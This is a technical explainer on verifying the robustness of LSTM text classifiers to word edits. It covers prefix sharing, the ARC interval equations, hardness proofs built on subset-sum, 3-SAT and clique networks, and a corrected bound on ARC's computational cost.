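| one substitution | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| one of each | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The total is 12, the number of nodes in the prefix tree.

The equations make a search for shared prefixes unnecessary because each set's label contains only what has happened so far: the position j in the original, the length i of the output and the number of uses of each transformation. "To the movie" and "to the film" both use H(2, 2, ∅), as would any other variant that leaves the first two words unchanged, and the program computes that set only once.

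There are also few sets. Each use of T_k changes the length by t_k − s_k, so j and S together fix i. For the 20-word sentence with up to two synonyms, only 60 sets are non-empty. However, those 60 sets contain 86,821 states in total (the nodes of the tree and its root), and the three sets for the complete sentence contain 1, 160 and 12,160 states. The equations avoid listing the variants as strings, but a verifier that solves the equations exactly still computes and stores a state for each variant. The combinatorial growth disappears only when ARC replaces each set with a single box of intervals.

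The equations take slightly more evaluations than the tree has nodes in two situations. Deleting either "very" from "a very very good film" gives the same string, so the program computes the same state twice unless it compares states. Replacements of several symbols also repeat some work. For example, to duplicate a word, the second line runs the cell over both copies, although the first line has already computed the state after the first copy.

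The sets also leave out states in the middle of a replaced block. If a rule swaps "to" and "the", the model passes through the state after "the" alone, but no H set contains that state because the swap is only half done. This is harmless if the answer depends only on the final state. Some LSTMs have an attention layer that uses the state after every word, so Zhang and colleagues define larger sets for them that include the intermediate states.

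### Which models can share prefixes

Memoization works for a recurrent model because its state contains everything about the prefix that can affect the rest of the computation. *Sparse Prefix Caching for Hybrid and Recurrent LLM Serving* (2026) uses the same property to answer requests to language models faster, because a recurrent layer needs only its current state to continue from a given token. But as Pan and colleagues point out, the state after seven tokens cannot be turned back into the state after five, so a program has to save a state at every point where it may later branch.

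A bidirectional LSTM reads the input once in each direction and combines the two final states. Its forward half can share prefixes, and its backward half can share suffixes. For the backward half, Zhang and colleagues reverse the input and each transformation's match and replacement functions. The 20-word example with two changes then needs two trees of 86,820 nodes each. An exact check must also track which forward and backward states belong to the same variant.

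Transformers use self-attention layers instead of a recurrent state. These layers compute a new vector for each position by combining information from other positions, including later ones in the bidirectional transformers often used for classification. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, identify this dependence on all positions as a difficulty that recurrent networks do not pose. If the last word changes from "movie" to "film", the vectors for earlier words such as "to" and "the" also change from the first attention layer onwards. Two variants with the same first 19 words may therefore share almost no intermediate results, and enumeration has to process each variant from the start. Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, report that on long sentences with free synonym substitution, enumeration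 would take two to three orders of magnitude more time than their verifier.

Transformers that generate text are usually causal, meaning each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so variants can share the computation for a common prefix. Programs that run these models store a key vector and a value vector for each token at each layer, and reuse them for every request that begins with the same tokens. Some keep these vectors in a radix tree, a compact form of prefix tree. The stored data grows with the length of the prefix, and each new token attends to all of it, so a node deep in the tree takes more work than one near the root. With an LSTM, every node takes the same work because the state has a fixed size.

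The ARC equations assume a recurrent state. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) describes ARC as the only method that could verify arbitrary combinations of insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps, though it was limited to recursive models such as LSTMs. The equivalence in the paper's title is part of an effort to extend such guarantees to causal transformers.

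### What exhaustive checking is still good for

When there are few possible perturbations, checking all of them gives the exact answer, and researchers use it to measure the error of faster methods. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) compares shorter proofs about a small transformer's performance with the baseline of running the model on every possible sequence.

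Exhaustive checking can show that an attack is too weak. Huang and colleagues trained a character-level classifier on adversarial examples from the HotFlip attack. With up to three typing errors allowed, the model withstood HotFlip on 74.9% of the SST test sentences, but it classified every variant correctly for only 25.8%. HotFlip had missed a successful change in about half of the sentences. With synonym substitutions, which produce far fewer variants, the two figures were 76.8% and 74.6%.

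Exhaustive checking also finds the specific inputs on which the model fails. Among the failures that HotFlip missed, one review's predicted label changed from positive to negative when "too rarely provides" became "too rarely gives", and another's did when "your" became "tour". Each is a definite model error that a developer can examine, whereas an interval verifier that fails to certify a sentence provides no such example.

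An attack can also be nearly perfect. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested their AG News classifier with an attack called Charmer. At one character edit, 62.20% of the texts withstood Charmer and 62.07% withstood every possible edit, so the attack missed almost nothing. IBP certified only 29.10%, less than half of the robust texts. There is no exhaustive figure for two edits. 46.47% of the texts withstood Charmer, and the only verifier that could handle two edits certified 13.93%, so the true share of robust texts is between those two numbers.

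## Why exact verification is hard in the worst case

Sharing prefixes still takes at least one cell evaluation per variant. An exact method that also merges equal states can need far fewer evaluations, but only for some networks. If a sound and complete verifier ran in polynomial time on every recurrent network, P would equal NP, which few computer scientists believe. The implication holds even for networks whose state is a single number.

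### A network that adds numbers

Take n positive integers a_1, …, a_n and a positive target T. The symbol at position t is either 0 or a_t. The original input has 0 everywhere, and any number of positions may change, so there are 2^n variants. The cell adds each symbol to the state:

h_t = h_{t-1} + x_t, starting from h_0 = 0.

The final state h is then the sum of the chosen numbers. The output layer uses the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), a common building block of neural networks:

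g(h) = ReLU(h − T + 1) − 2 ReLU(h − T) + ReLU(h − T − 1).

For whole numbers h and T, g is 1 when h = T and 0 otherwise. At h = T + 1, for instance, the three terms are 2, −2 and 0. The network returns the label "hit" if g is above 1/2 and "miss" if it is below. The original input sums to 0, so its correct label is "miss", and the loss is g − 1/2. The network is robust on this input exactly when no subset of the a_t adds up to T.

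Deciding whether such a subset exists is the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete. NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. Here the proof is the subset itself. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time, so a polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would yield one for every problem in NP.

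Robustness is the opposite question. A single failing variant proves that a model is not robust, and checking it takes one run of the model. This puts verification in coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" has a short proof, at least for networks with ReLU units and rational weights. (An LSTM's tanh function has irrational values, so the argument also needs a rounding rule.) Since any subset sum problem can be written as a verification problem for the adding network, exact verification is coNP-complete, even when each position has only two choices and the cell only adds.

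Unless NP = coNP, which most researchers also doubt, some robust inputs have no short proof of robustness, so a verifier could not find one even with unlimited time. Even rough bounds are hard to guarantee. The largest value of g over all variants is either 0 or 1, so an algorithm that always found this maximum to within a constant factor would solve subset sum. A fast, sound verifier must therefore abstain on some robust inputs, and it cannot guarantee bounds within any fixed factor of the true maximum.

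### Four numbers by hand

Let the numbers be 2, 3, 5 and 7. A verifier can compute the set of distinct states after each step and discard repetitions:

| Step | Number | Distinct states | Prefixes | Evaluations with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0, 2, 3, 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 0, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8, 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 7 | 0, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12, 14, 15, 17 | 16 | 14 |

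A state first repeats at step 3, where 2 + 3 and 5 alone both give the state 5. Any later input has the same effect after either prefix, so the verifier continues from only one of them. With merging, verification takes 28 cell evaluations, compared with 30 for the prefix tree and 64 for plain enumeration.

If T = 11, the network is robust, because 11 is not in the last row. If T = 12, it is not robust, because 5 + 7 and 2 + 3 + 7 both equal 12. Knowing only the smallest and largest final states, 0 and 17, is not enough to decide either case.

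### When exact merging is cheap

Merging saves little with four numbers, but it can save a great deal on longer inputs. If at most D distinct states occur after any step and each position has m alternatives, the cost is at most

L × D × (m + 1) cell evaluations,

that is, length times distinct states times choices. With a budget, the verifier also has to record how many changes led to each state, which multiplies the bound by at most δ + 1.

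Twenty integers of at most 100 each have sums of at most 2,000, so D is at most 2,001 and merging takes at most 20 × 2,001 × 2 = 80,040 evaluations. The prefix tree has 2,097,150 nodes. With 40 such integers, the bound on merging rises to 320,080, while the prefix tree grows to about 2.2 trillion nodes.

Such a method is called pseudo-polynomial because its running time is polynomial in the values of the integers but exponential in the number of digits needed to write them. Adding ten digits to each integer lengthens the input only slightly but raises the bound on D by a factor of ten billion. With the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8, all 16 sums differ, so merging saves nothing. That case is still easy because every total from 0 to 15 occurs, but there is no obvious shortcut for long integers without such a pattern.

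Small integers help only while the state contains few of them. A second network shows why. It encodes 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. The formula is a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one of three conditions to hold, such as "x is true" or "y is false". Position i of the input sets the i-th variable to true or false. The state has one counter h_c for each clause c, and each symbol adds 1 to the counters of the clauses it satisfies. The output layer computes

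ReLU(1 − Σ_c ReLU(1 − h_c)),

which is 1 if every clause is satisfied and 0 otherwise. The network is robust exactly when no choice of values satisfies the formula. Since 3-SAT is NP-complete, verification is again coNP-complete, although no counter ever exceeds 3. With 100 clauses there are up to 4^100 possible states, so merging offers no useful guarantee.

### Recurrent networks and finite automata

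A finite automaton has a fixed, finite set of states and a table that gives the next state for every state and symbol. Exact merging amounts to running an automaton on all variants at once. If a model were an automaton with ten states, checking a 20-word sentence with nine choices per word would take at most 20 × 10 × 9 = 1,800 table look-ups, even though the sentence has about 1.2 × 10^19 variants.

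Every network on a real computer is a finite automaton, because it stores its state in a limited number of bits. For a fixed network, the cost of exact verification therefore grows only linearly with the length of the input once the input is long enough. This linear growth has no practical value for an LSTM, because a state of 200 32-bit numbers can take up to 2^6400 values, far more than the number of variants of any sentence.

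A much smaller automaton might still imitate the network well. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, extracted such automata from networks trained on the Tomita grammars, seven simple languages of 0s and 1s. They ran a trained network on many strings, collected its states and grouped nearby states into clusters, each of which became one state of the automaton. They then counted how often the network moved from one cluster to another, kept the frequent transitions and simplified the result.

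For one type of network, the researchers repeated the extraction 130 times per language. The extraction always recovered the correct automaton for the simplest language, did so half the time for another, and succeeded 75% of the time on average. They also measured fidelity, the share of test strings on which the automaton and its source network agree. After they flipped four labels in the training data, fidelity ranged from 0.40 to 1.00 across five types of network and three languages. The network whose automaton had the lowest fidelity was itself at least 99% accurate.

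A proof about the automaton applies to the network only if, for every symbol, all network states in a cluster move to the cluster given in the table, and all states in a cluster lead to the same answer. Clustering guarantees neither condition. States in one cluster are close but usually not equal, and later symbols can drive them apart. Leaving out rare transitions also removes the kind of behaviour that an adversarial input may trigger. In the adding network with T = 12, a cluster containing 10, 12 and 14 would mostly contain "miss" states. An automaton that labelled the whole cluster "miss" would look robust, although the network fails.

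Agreement on the test strings is not enough either. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the networks' robustness by running them directly, and used each language's true automaton to decide which edited strings should keep their label. In one language, the run of 0s after any odd-length run of 1s must have even length. A plain recurrent network had learned this rule for short strings. On strings of length 200 that belonged to the language and that it classified correctly, the network was robust to a single edit in only about 4% of cases.

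### Discrete and continuous sets of inputs

The best-known hardness result in neural network verification concerns continuous inputs. In 2017 Katz and colleagues, who developed the verifier Reluplex, stated that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network maps some input in a given region to an output in another given region. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in both halves of the proof.

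The first half of the proof must show that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues proposed guessing the bad input and checking it, but a real number can have infinitely many digits, and they gave no bound on how many the guess would need. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLU units are active, meaning they pass their value on instead of returning 0. Once this pattern is fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can find a bad input that fits the pattern in polynomial time, if one exists.

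The second half of the proof must show that the problem is NP-hard, by encoding 3-SAT in a network. This requires real-valued inputs to act like true-or-false values, which the original construction did not fully ensure. The corrected result holds even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output number, and for networks whose weights and biases take only one negative value, zero and one positive value.

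With continuous inputs, the difficulty comes from the number of activation patterns, which can be as high as 2^k for k ReLU units. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of these units is bounded. The adding network has only three such units, all in the output layer, so it is easy to verify on continuous inputs. If each x_t can be any number from 0 to a_t, the total can be any number from 0 to the sum of the a_t. In the example with 2, 3, 5 and 7, a symbol of 1 in the last position gives 2 + 3 + 5 + 1 = 11, so the network fails for T = 11, although it is robust on the discrete inputs.

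A verifier for text may replace a word list with a continuous region that contains all the word vectors. Even if its answer for that region is exact, the verifier is sound but not complete for the word list, because the region also contains points that do not correspond to any word.

*Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) classifies the problems for discrete word lists. Finding a failing variant is in NP, finding one with the fewest changes is NP-hard, proving that none exists is in coNP, and counting the failures is #P-hard. For the coNP result, the paper cites 2017 work by Katz and colleagues on continuous inputs, but the adding network gives a direct proof for discrete inputs.

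### Counting the failures

The class #P contains problems of counting solutions rather than deciding whether one exists. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, since a count of zero means no solution exists. In the adding network with T = 12, two of the 16 variants fail. An exact merging method can find such counts if it stores, with each state, the number of prefixes that lead to it. Its running time is again pseudo-polynomial.

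*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) proves that it is #P-hard to measure what share of a recurrent network's possible states, by volume, leads to an unwanted action, such as a collision. The networks control agents that see only part of their surroundings and use the state to remember the rest. The proof considers a single time step with the current observation fixed. The old state is then the only input, so the recurrent network acts as an ordinary feedforward network, for which earlier work had already proved the problem #P-hard.

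The result therefore does not depend on long sequences, and concerns a continuous volume rather than a number of sentences. In the experiments, an exact calculation took 223 seconds for a small maze with a state of 4 numbers, and about 1,050 seconds for a larger maze with a state of 8 numbers. For a still larger maze with a state of 12 numbers, it did not finish within 45 minutes.

### A fixed number of changes

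The hardness proofs above allow every position to change. With a fixed budget of δ changes, the number of variants grows only like L^δ, so checking them all takes polynomial time, as Yang and colleagues state in a theorem. They add that the complete list of variants and answers is a proof that another program can check.

The exponent δ still makes this impractical for larger budgets, so a better algorithm would need to take δ out of the exponent of L. A third network gives a reason to doubt that this is possible. Take a graph with L vertices and let a change at position i mean "choose vertex i". The state counts the chosen vertices in c. For each pair of vertices u and v without an edge between them, it also has a counter h_uv of how many of the two are chosen. The output layer computes

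ReLU(c − δ + 1 − Σ ReLU(h_uv − 1)),

where the sum runs over all pairs without an edge. The result is 1 only if the input has exactly δ changes and every two chosen vertices have an edge between them. Such a group of vertices is a clique, so the network is robust within the budget exactly when the graph has no clique of size δ.

Finding a clique of size δ is the standard example of a W[1]-hard problem. Researchers believe that no algorithm for such problems runs in time f(δ) times a fixed power of the input size, for any function f. An exact verifier with that running time would contradict this belief. Until October 2026, a stronger assumption supported the more precise claim that the exponent on the input size must grow in proportion to δ.

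### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

That assumption was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999. It holds that there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. P ≠ NP is a weaker assumption, since it rules out only polynomial-time algorithms.

In October 2026 the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs that ETH is false. The algorithm in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also counts the solutions, and one of the company's internal models found its core without human input. By late November there was a simpler refutation, which Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026),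 a post on the blog Computational Complexity. For n variables and m clauses it is

(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. With base-2 logarithms and without the hidden constants, it is still n/2 when n = 2^256.

Lower bounds that assumed ETH no longer have support. One of them concerned verification over continuous inputs. A ReLU network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n units per hidden layer divides its input space into at most about n^((ℓ−1)d) regions, on each of which it is linear. A verifier can enumerate these regions and solve a linear program in each. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) argued that this method is essentially optimal, which would make its exponent δ essentially unavoidable. Theargument relied on the ETH-based bound that finding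 a clique of size k takes time n^Ω(k). The paper turned a graph whose vertices have k colours into a network with k inputs, whose largest output depends on whether the graph has a clique with one vertex of each colour. A much faster verifier would therefore have found cliques faster than ETH allowed.

The optimality claim no longer has a proof, but it may still be true, because the failure of ETH does not make its consequences false, as noted in Computational Complexity. Froese and colleagues' NP-hardness and W[1]-hardness results still stand because they did not assume ETH. They include a proof that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the maximum output of a ReLU network within any constant factor unless P = NP. Exact verification for discrete inputs also remains coNP-complete.

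The new algorithms do not speed up the adding network either. Fortnow writes that they give nothing new for subset sum, whose best algorithms still take roughly 2^(n/2) steps. One such algorithm splits the numbers into two halves, lists all the sums of each half, and looks for one sum from each list that together make T. For 40 numbers, this means listing about 2 million sums instead of a trillion. It works because the sums of the second half do not depend on the first half. In most recurrent networks, the effect of the later words depends on the state the earlier words produced, so a verifier cannot process the two halves separately.

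Translating a verification problem into 3-SAT to apply the new algorithm adds too many variables. Describing the 200-number states of an LSTM over 20 words takes 20 × 200 × 32 = 128,000 true-or-false variables, before any for the arithmetic, although 64 are enough to encode the choice among all 9^20 variants. Enumeration solves the problem in about 2^64 runs, so an algorithm slightly faster than 2^128,000 does not help.

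The new method also has no advantage on inputs of realistic size. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate that its algorithm is a plain exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. Practical programs for such formulas use conflict-driven clause learning, which derives a new clause from each dead end to avoid repeating it. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will beat conflict-driven clause learning.

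## Merging states into intervals: the cost for recurrent models

A fast, sound verifier has to abstain on some robust inputs. ARC does so to keep its computation growing only in proportion to the length of the input. It keeps the exact equations for shared prefixes but replaces each set of states with one box, which is a lower and an upper bound for every number in the state. A box takes up the same space however many states it covers.

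### Arithmetic with intervals

An interval [l, u] contains every real number from l to u. To push intervals through a network, a verifier needs a rule for each operation. A rule is sound if the interval it returns contains every result the operation can give for inputs in the input intervals. A verifier needs three such rules for an LSTM.

For sums, the verifier adds the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately:

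[l, u] + [l′, u′] = [l + l′, u + u′].

Multiplying by a fixed weight scales both bounds, and a negative weight also swaps them. With weights 2 and −1, inputs in [0, 1] and [3, 5] give a weighted sum in [2·0 − 5, 2·1 − 3] = [−5, −1]. Jia and colleagues write this rule using each interval's centre and radius. The weights multiply the centres, and their absolute values multiply the radii. In the example, the centre is 2·0.5 − 4 = −3 and the radius is 2·0.5 + 1·1 = 2, which gives [−5, −1] again. A layer of weights therefore takes two ordinary matrix multiplications, one for the centres and one for the radii.

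For an increasing function g, such as tanh or the sigmoid function that keeps gates between 0 and 1, the endpoints are enough:

g([l, u]) = [g(l), g(u)].

The proof in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) takes one line: if l ≤ x ≤ u, then g(l) ≤ g(x) ≤ g(u).

The gates of an LSTM multiply two uncertain numbers. When one factor is fixed, the product is linear in the other, so its extreme values occur where both factors are at an endpoint. The verifier computes all four combinations and keeps the smallest and the largest:

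[l, u] × [l′, u′] = [min P, max P], where P = {l·l′, l·u′, u·l′, u·u′}.

Suppose an LSTM's memory is a single number that lies in [−2, 1] before a step, and the forget gate lies in [0.5, 0.9]. Multiplying their endpoints gives −1, 0.5, −1.8 and 0.9, so the part of the old memory that remains lies in [−1.8, 0.9]. If the input gate lies in [0.2, 0.4] and the candidate in [−1, 0.5], the part that enters lies in [−0.4, 0.2]. Adding the two parts gives a new memory in [−2.2, 1.1]. Applying tanh gives about [−0.98, 0.80], and multiplying by an output gate in [0.6, 0.8] gives a new hidden state in about [−0.78, 0.64].

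A step on intervals takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary step. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, count two additional passes through the network to compute the bounds. They worked with image classifiers, which have no gates, but gates barely affect this ratio. An LSTM with 100 numbers in its hidden state does at least 40,000 multiplications per step in its weight matrices and only 300 in its gates, so quadrupling the gate multiplications adds little to the total.

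Each rule is as tight as possible on its own, but a chain of them usually isn't, because every rule treats its inputs as independent. If x lies in [0, 1], then x − x is always 0, but the rule for sums gives [−1, 1]. Albarghouthi's *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls intervals non-relational because they cannot express a link between two numbers. All the gates of an LSTM depend on the same word and the same previous state, so an interval step also allows combinations of gate values that never occur together.

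### Hulls and joins

ARC forms boxes in two situations. The first is when a word has several permitted replacements. Each word is a vector, and the hull of a set of vectors X, written α(X), is the smallest box that contains them all. In each coordinate, the box runs from the smallest value in X to the largest. In a one-coordinate example from Zhang and colleagues, "movie" is 0.1 and "film" is 0.15, so α({movie, film}) = [0.1, 0.15]. When a replacement has several words, ARC takes a separate hull at each position in the replacement.

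ARC also has to merge boxes of states that come from different edits. The join of two intervals is the smallest interval that contains both:

[l, u] ⊔ [l′, u′] = [min(l, l′), max(u, u′)].

The join of [1, 2] and [10, 12] is [1, 12]. It contains 5, which was in neither interval, so the verifier must treat 5 as a possible state from then on. Boxes are joined the same way in each coordinate.

### The equations with boxes

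Recall that H(i, j, S) is the set of states after a string of length i, made from the first j symbols of the input with exactly the changes in the sub-budget S. Write Ĥ(i, j, S) for the box that replaces it, and ĉell for the cell computed with interval arithmetic. The starting box Ĥ(0, 0, ∅) contains only h_0. The other boxes follow from

Ĥ(i, j, S) = ĉell(α({x_j}), Ĥ(i−1, j−1, S))

  ⊔ ⨆_k ĉell(α(f_k(x_{j−s_k+1} … x_j)), Ĥ(i−t_k, j−s_k, S−T_k)),

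where k runs over the transformations that S uses and that match the last s_k symbols. Empty sets have no box and drop out of the join. Compared with the exact equations, a hull replaces the set of replacements and a join replaces the union. The final box F̂ is the join of Ĥ(i, L, S) over all lengths i and all sub-budgets S. For substitutions alone, the equations reduce to a dynamic programme that Xu and colleagues published in 2020.

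Take "to the movie" again, with one permitted deletion of "to" or "the" and one permitted replacement of "movie" by "film" or "movies".

- After "to", the verifier has evaluated the cell once, for the unchanged word. If "to" is deleted, the box is still h_0, so that case needs no evaluation.
- At "the", it evaluates the cell twice, once after "to" and once from h_0. It joins the second result with the box it already has for "to", because deleting "the" leads back to that state. There are now two boxes, one for no deletion and one for exactly one deletion.
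- At the last word, each of the two boxes goes through the cell twice, once with "movie" and once with the hull of "film" and "movies".

The total is 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 interval evaluations, compared with 12 ordinary evaluations for the exact equations. An interval evaluation takes about as much work as two ordinary ones, so intervals are slightly slower here. They become worthwhile only when there are many more than nine variants.

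### Why a certificate is sound

We can prove by induction on j, the number of original symbols processed so far, that every box contains the set it replaces, i.e. H(i, j, S) ⊆ Ĥ(i, j, S) for all i, j and S.

1. For j = 0, no symbol is available to change. The only state is h_0, and the starting box contains it.
2. Suppose the claim holds for all smaller values of j, and take any state h in H(i, j, S). By the exact equations, h has one of two forms.
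3. If x_j is unchanged, then h = cell(x_j, h′) for some h′ in H(i−1, j−1, S). By assumption, h′ lies in the corresponding box. Since the interval rules are sound, h lies in the first box of the join.
4. If transformation T_k rewrote the last symbols, then h = cell(z, h′), where z is a permitted replacement and h′ lies in H(i−t_k, j−s_k, S−T_k). The hull contains z, and by assumption the earlier box contains h′. So h lies in the box for T_k.
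5. A join contains everything in its parts, so h lies in Ĥ(i, j, S) in both cases.

Step 4 requires s_k to be at least 1, so that j−s_k is smaller than j. Steps 3 and 4 use the fact that a chain of sound rules is sound, meaning that if each operation's interval contains all of that operation's possible results, the final interval contains all possible final results.

F̂ therefore contains the final state of every variant. The verifier pushes F̂ through the output layer and the loss, again with interval arithmetic, to get an upper bound on the worst loss. It certifies the input if this bound is negative and abstains otherwise.

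### Counting the evaluations

As in the exact equations, the position j and the sub-budget S fix the output length i. If S uses T_k exactly c_k times, a non-empty set must have

i = j + Σ_k c_k (t_k − s_k).

After one deletion, for example, the first ten words can only give a string of nine. With ∏(δ_k + 1) sub-budgets, there are at most about L × ∏(δ_k + 1) non-empty sets. To fill each one, the verifier tries the unchanged symbol and up to n transformations, so the number of steps is at most

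L × (n + 1) × ∏(δ_k + 1).

A step here means running the cell over one replacement. A synonym takes one cell evaluation, a duplicated word takes two, and a deletion takes none because it only copies a box.

The sentence of 20 words with 8 synonyms each and at most two changes has one transformation and three sub-budgets. The bound is 20 × 2 × 3 = 120. The exact count is lower, because two words can't have changed before the second word:

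| Changes so far | Current word unchanged | Current word replaced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | – | 20 |
| 1 | 19 | 20 | 39 |
| 2 | 18 | 19 | 37 |

That makes 96 interval evaluations, which take about as much work as 192 ordinary ones. For a single substitution rule, the general formula is

L(2δ + 1) − δ²,

and it gives these numbers:

| Words, budget | Prefix tree | Interval evaluations |
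|---|---|---|
| 20 words, δ = 2 | 86,820 | 96 |
| 20 words, δ = 3 | 3,151,140 | 131 |
| 40 words, δ = 2 | 688,840 | 196 |
| 40 words, δ = 3 | 52,539,080 | 271 |

For a 20-word input, permitting one more change multiplies the size of the tree by 36 but adds only 35 interval evaluations. If up to two of the words may also be deleted, the input has about 2.1 million edited versions, and ARC takes 273 evaluations.

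If any number of words may change, the verifier doesn't need to count changes. It can take the hull of each word and all its synonyms and pass a single box along the sentence, as Jia and colleagues did. The 20-word sentence then takes 20 interval evaluations to cover about 1.2 × 10^19 variants. A budget therefore makes interval verification slower, although it makes exact verification faster. The extra evaluations make the final box narrower, because it doesn't have to cover sentences with more changes than the budget allows.

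The verifier also needs little memory. To process a word, it only needs the boxes from the last few positions, as far back as the longest pattern that a rule can match. With synonyms alone, that is three boxes for the example above, or 1,200 numbers for the LSTMs of Zhang and colleagues.

### The missing +1

The theorem in the 2021 paper states the cost as

O(L × n × ∏δ_k) cell evaluations,

with δ_k where the derivation gives δ_k + 1. The proof says that the number of non-empty boxes is of the order of L × ∏δ_k, but a rule with a budget of δ_k has δ_k + 1 possible use counts, because zero is one of them. Zhang repeats the formula in the 2024 thesis.

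For δ_k ≥ 1, δ_k + 1 is at most twice δ_k, so the correct product is at most 2^n times the printed one, where n is the number of rules. This is a constant factor if n is fixed. But n is a variable in the formula, and the difference can be large, up to 2^n, when there are many rules with small budgets.

The 2021 paper has such a case in its specification for film reviews, which contains five rules. The first exchanges phrases such as "this is" and "it 's", the second exchanges phrases such as "the movie" and "this film", the third deletes "one of" before a superlative, and the fourth duplicates a question mark or exclamation mark. These four each have a budget of 1, and the fifth, which substitutes synonyms, has a budget of 2. The product of the budgets is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 2 = 2, while the number of sub-budgets is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 48.

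The printed bound fails in an extreme case, the earlier specification with twenty synonym rules, one for each word and each with a budget of 1. After j words, ARC has a separate box for every subset of those words that may have changed. That makes 2^j boxes, each of which takes one evaluation, so the total is 2 + 4 + … + 2^20 = 2,097,150 interval evaluations. The printed formula gives 20 × 20 × 1 = 400. If the number of words and rules grows together, the true count grows exponentially and the formula only quadratically, so no constant factor can make the bound hold. The equivalent single rule with a budget of 20 takes only 420 evaluations.

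Zhang and colleagues remark that n × ∏δ_k is "typically small" in practice and can count as a constant. The corrected factor for some of their own specifications is larger:

| Permitted changes | Rules n | n × ∏δ_k | (n + 1) × ∏(δ_k + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 synonym | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 stop-word deletions, 2 synonyms | 2 | 8 | 27 |
| 5 duplications, 5 synonyms | 2 | 50 | 108 |
| Film-review rules | 5 | 10 | 288 |

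None of these factors depends on the length of the sentence, so the computation is still linear in L, and a factor of a few hundred is manageable. The remark holds for the experiments in the paper. But the two formulas rank the specifications differently. Under the printed formula, the film-review rules should take a fifth as much computation as five duplications and five synonyms, whereas under the corrected one their bound is nearly three times higher.

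The corrected bound can also be too pessimistic, because a rule that matches nothing in a sentence creates no boxes. If a review contains "this film" once, one exclamation mark, several other words with synonyms and none of the other phrases, only 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 of the 48 sub-budgets are possible. More generally, a rule's budget in the bound can be replaced by its number of matches if that is smaller. A specification with hundreds of rules for rare phrases may need little computation for most sentences. But ten rules that all match in different places, each with a budget of 1, give a factor of 11 × 1,024 = 11,264.

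### Where the synonyms go

These counts don't depend on m, the number of synonyms per word. The verifier compares the m word vectors to find their hull, which takes no cell evaluations, and then runs the cell once on that hull. The 20-word sentence takes 96 interval evaluations whether each word has 8 synonyms or 8,000.

The synonyms still affect the result because they determine how wide the boxes are. In the one-coordinate example, the hull of "movie" and "film" is 0.05 wide. Adding a third word with the value 0.4 makes the hull six times as wide but doesn't change the number of evaluations. A certificate must then hold for every value between 0.1 and 0.4, including values that belong to no word or to a word that isn't on the list.

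With more coordinates, the box contains far more than the listed words. Jia and colleagues started from word vectors with 300 coordinates. A box with 300 sides of non-zero width has 2^300 corners, about 2 × 10^90, while a word and its 8 synonyms have only nine vectors. The box fits fairly well if those vectors spread out along the axes, but if they lie along a diagonal, most of the box is far from any of them. Jia and colleagues therefore trained an extra layer that transforms each word vector before the verifier computes the box, so that synonyms end up in smaller boxes. This layer processes every synonym separately, but it does so outside the recurrent cell.

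Joins widen the intervals in the same way. For the 20-word sentence, the box for exactly one change covers 160 states, one for each choice of changed word and replacement. The joined box doesn't record which position changed, and each later step has to cover every state in between.

### What merging loses on the subset-sum network

The adding network from the hardness proof shows how much precision this can take away. Its symbols are either 0 or a_t, its state is their sum, and it returns "hit" if the sum equals a target T. Let the numbers again be 2, 3, 5 and 7, with no limit on the number of changes. The hull of the choices at each step is [0, a_t], so the boxes are

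[0, 2], [0, 5], [0, 10], [0, 17].

Four interval evaluations replace the 30 evaluations of the prefix tree. For T = 18 or more, the final box lies below the target, so all three ReLU terms in the output are 0 and the verifier certifies the network. For any whole number T from 1 to 17, the box contains T, so the verifier cannot rule out a hit and abstains. Abstaining is correct for 11 of these targets, because some subset adds up to T. For the other six (1, 4, 6, 11, 13 and 16), the network is robust but the verifier cannot certify it.

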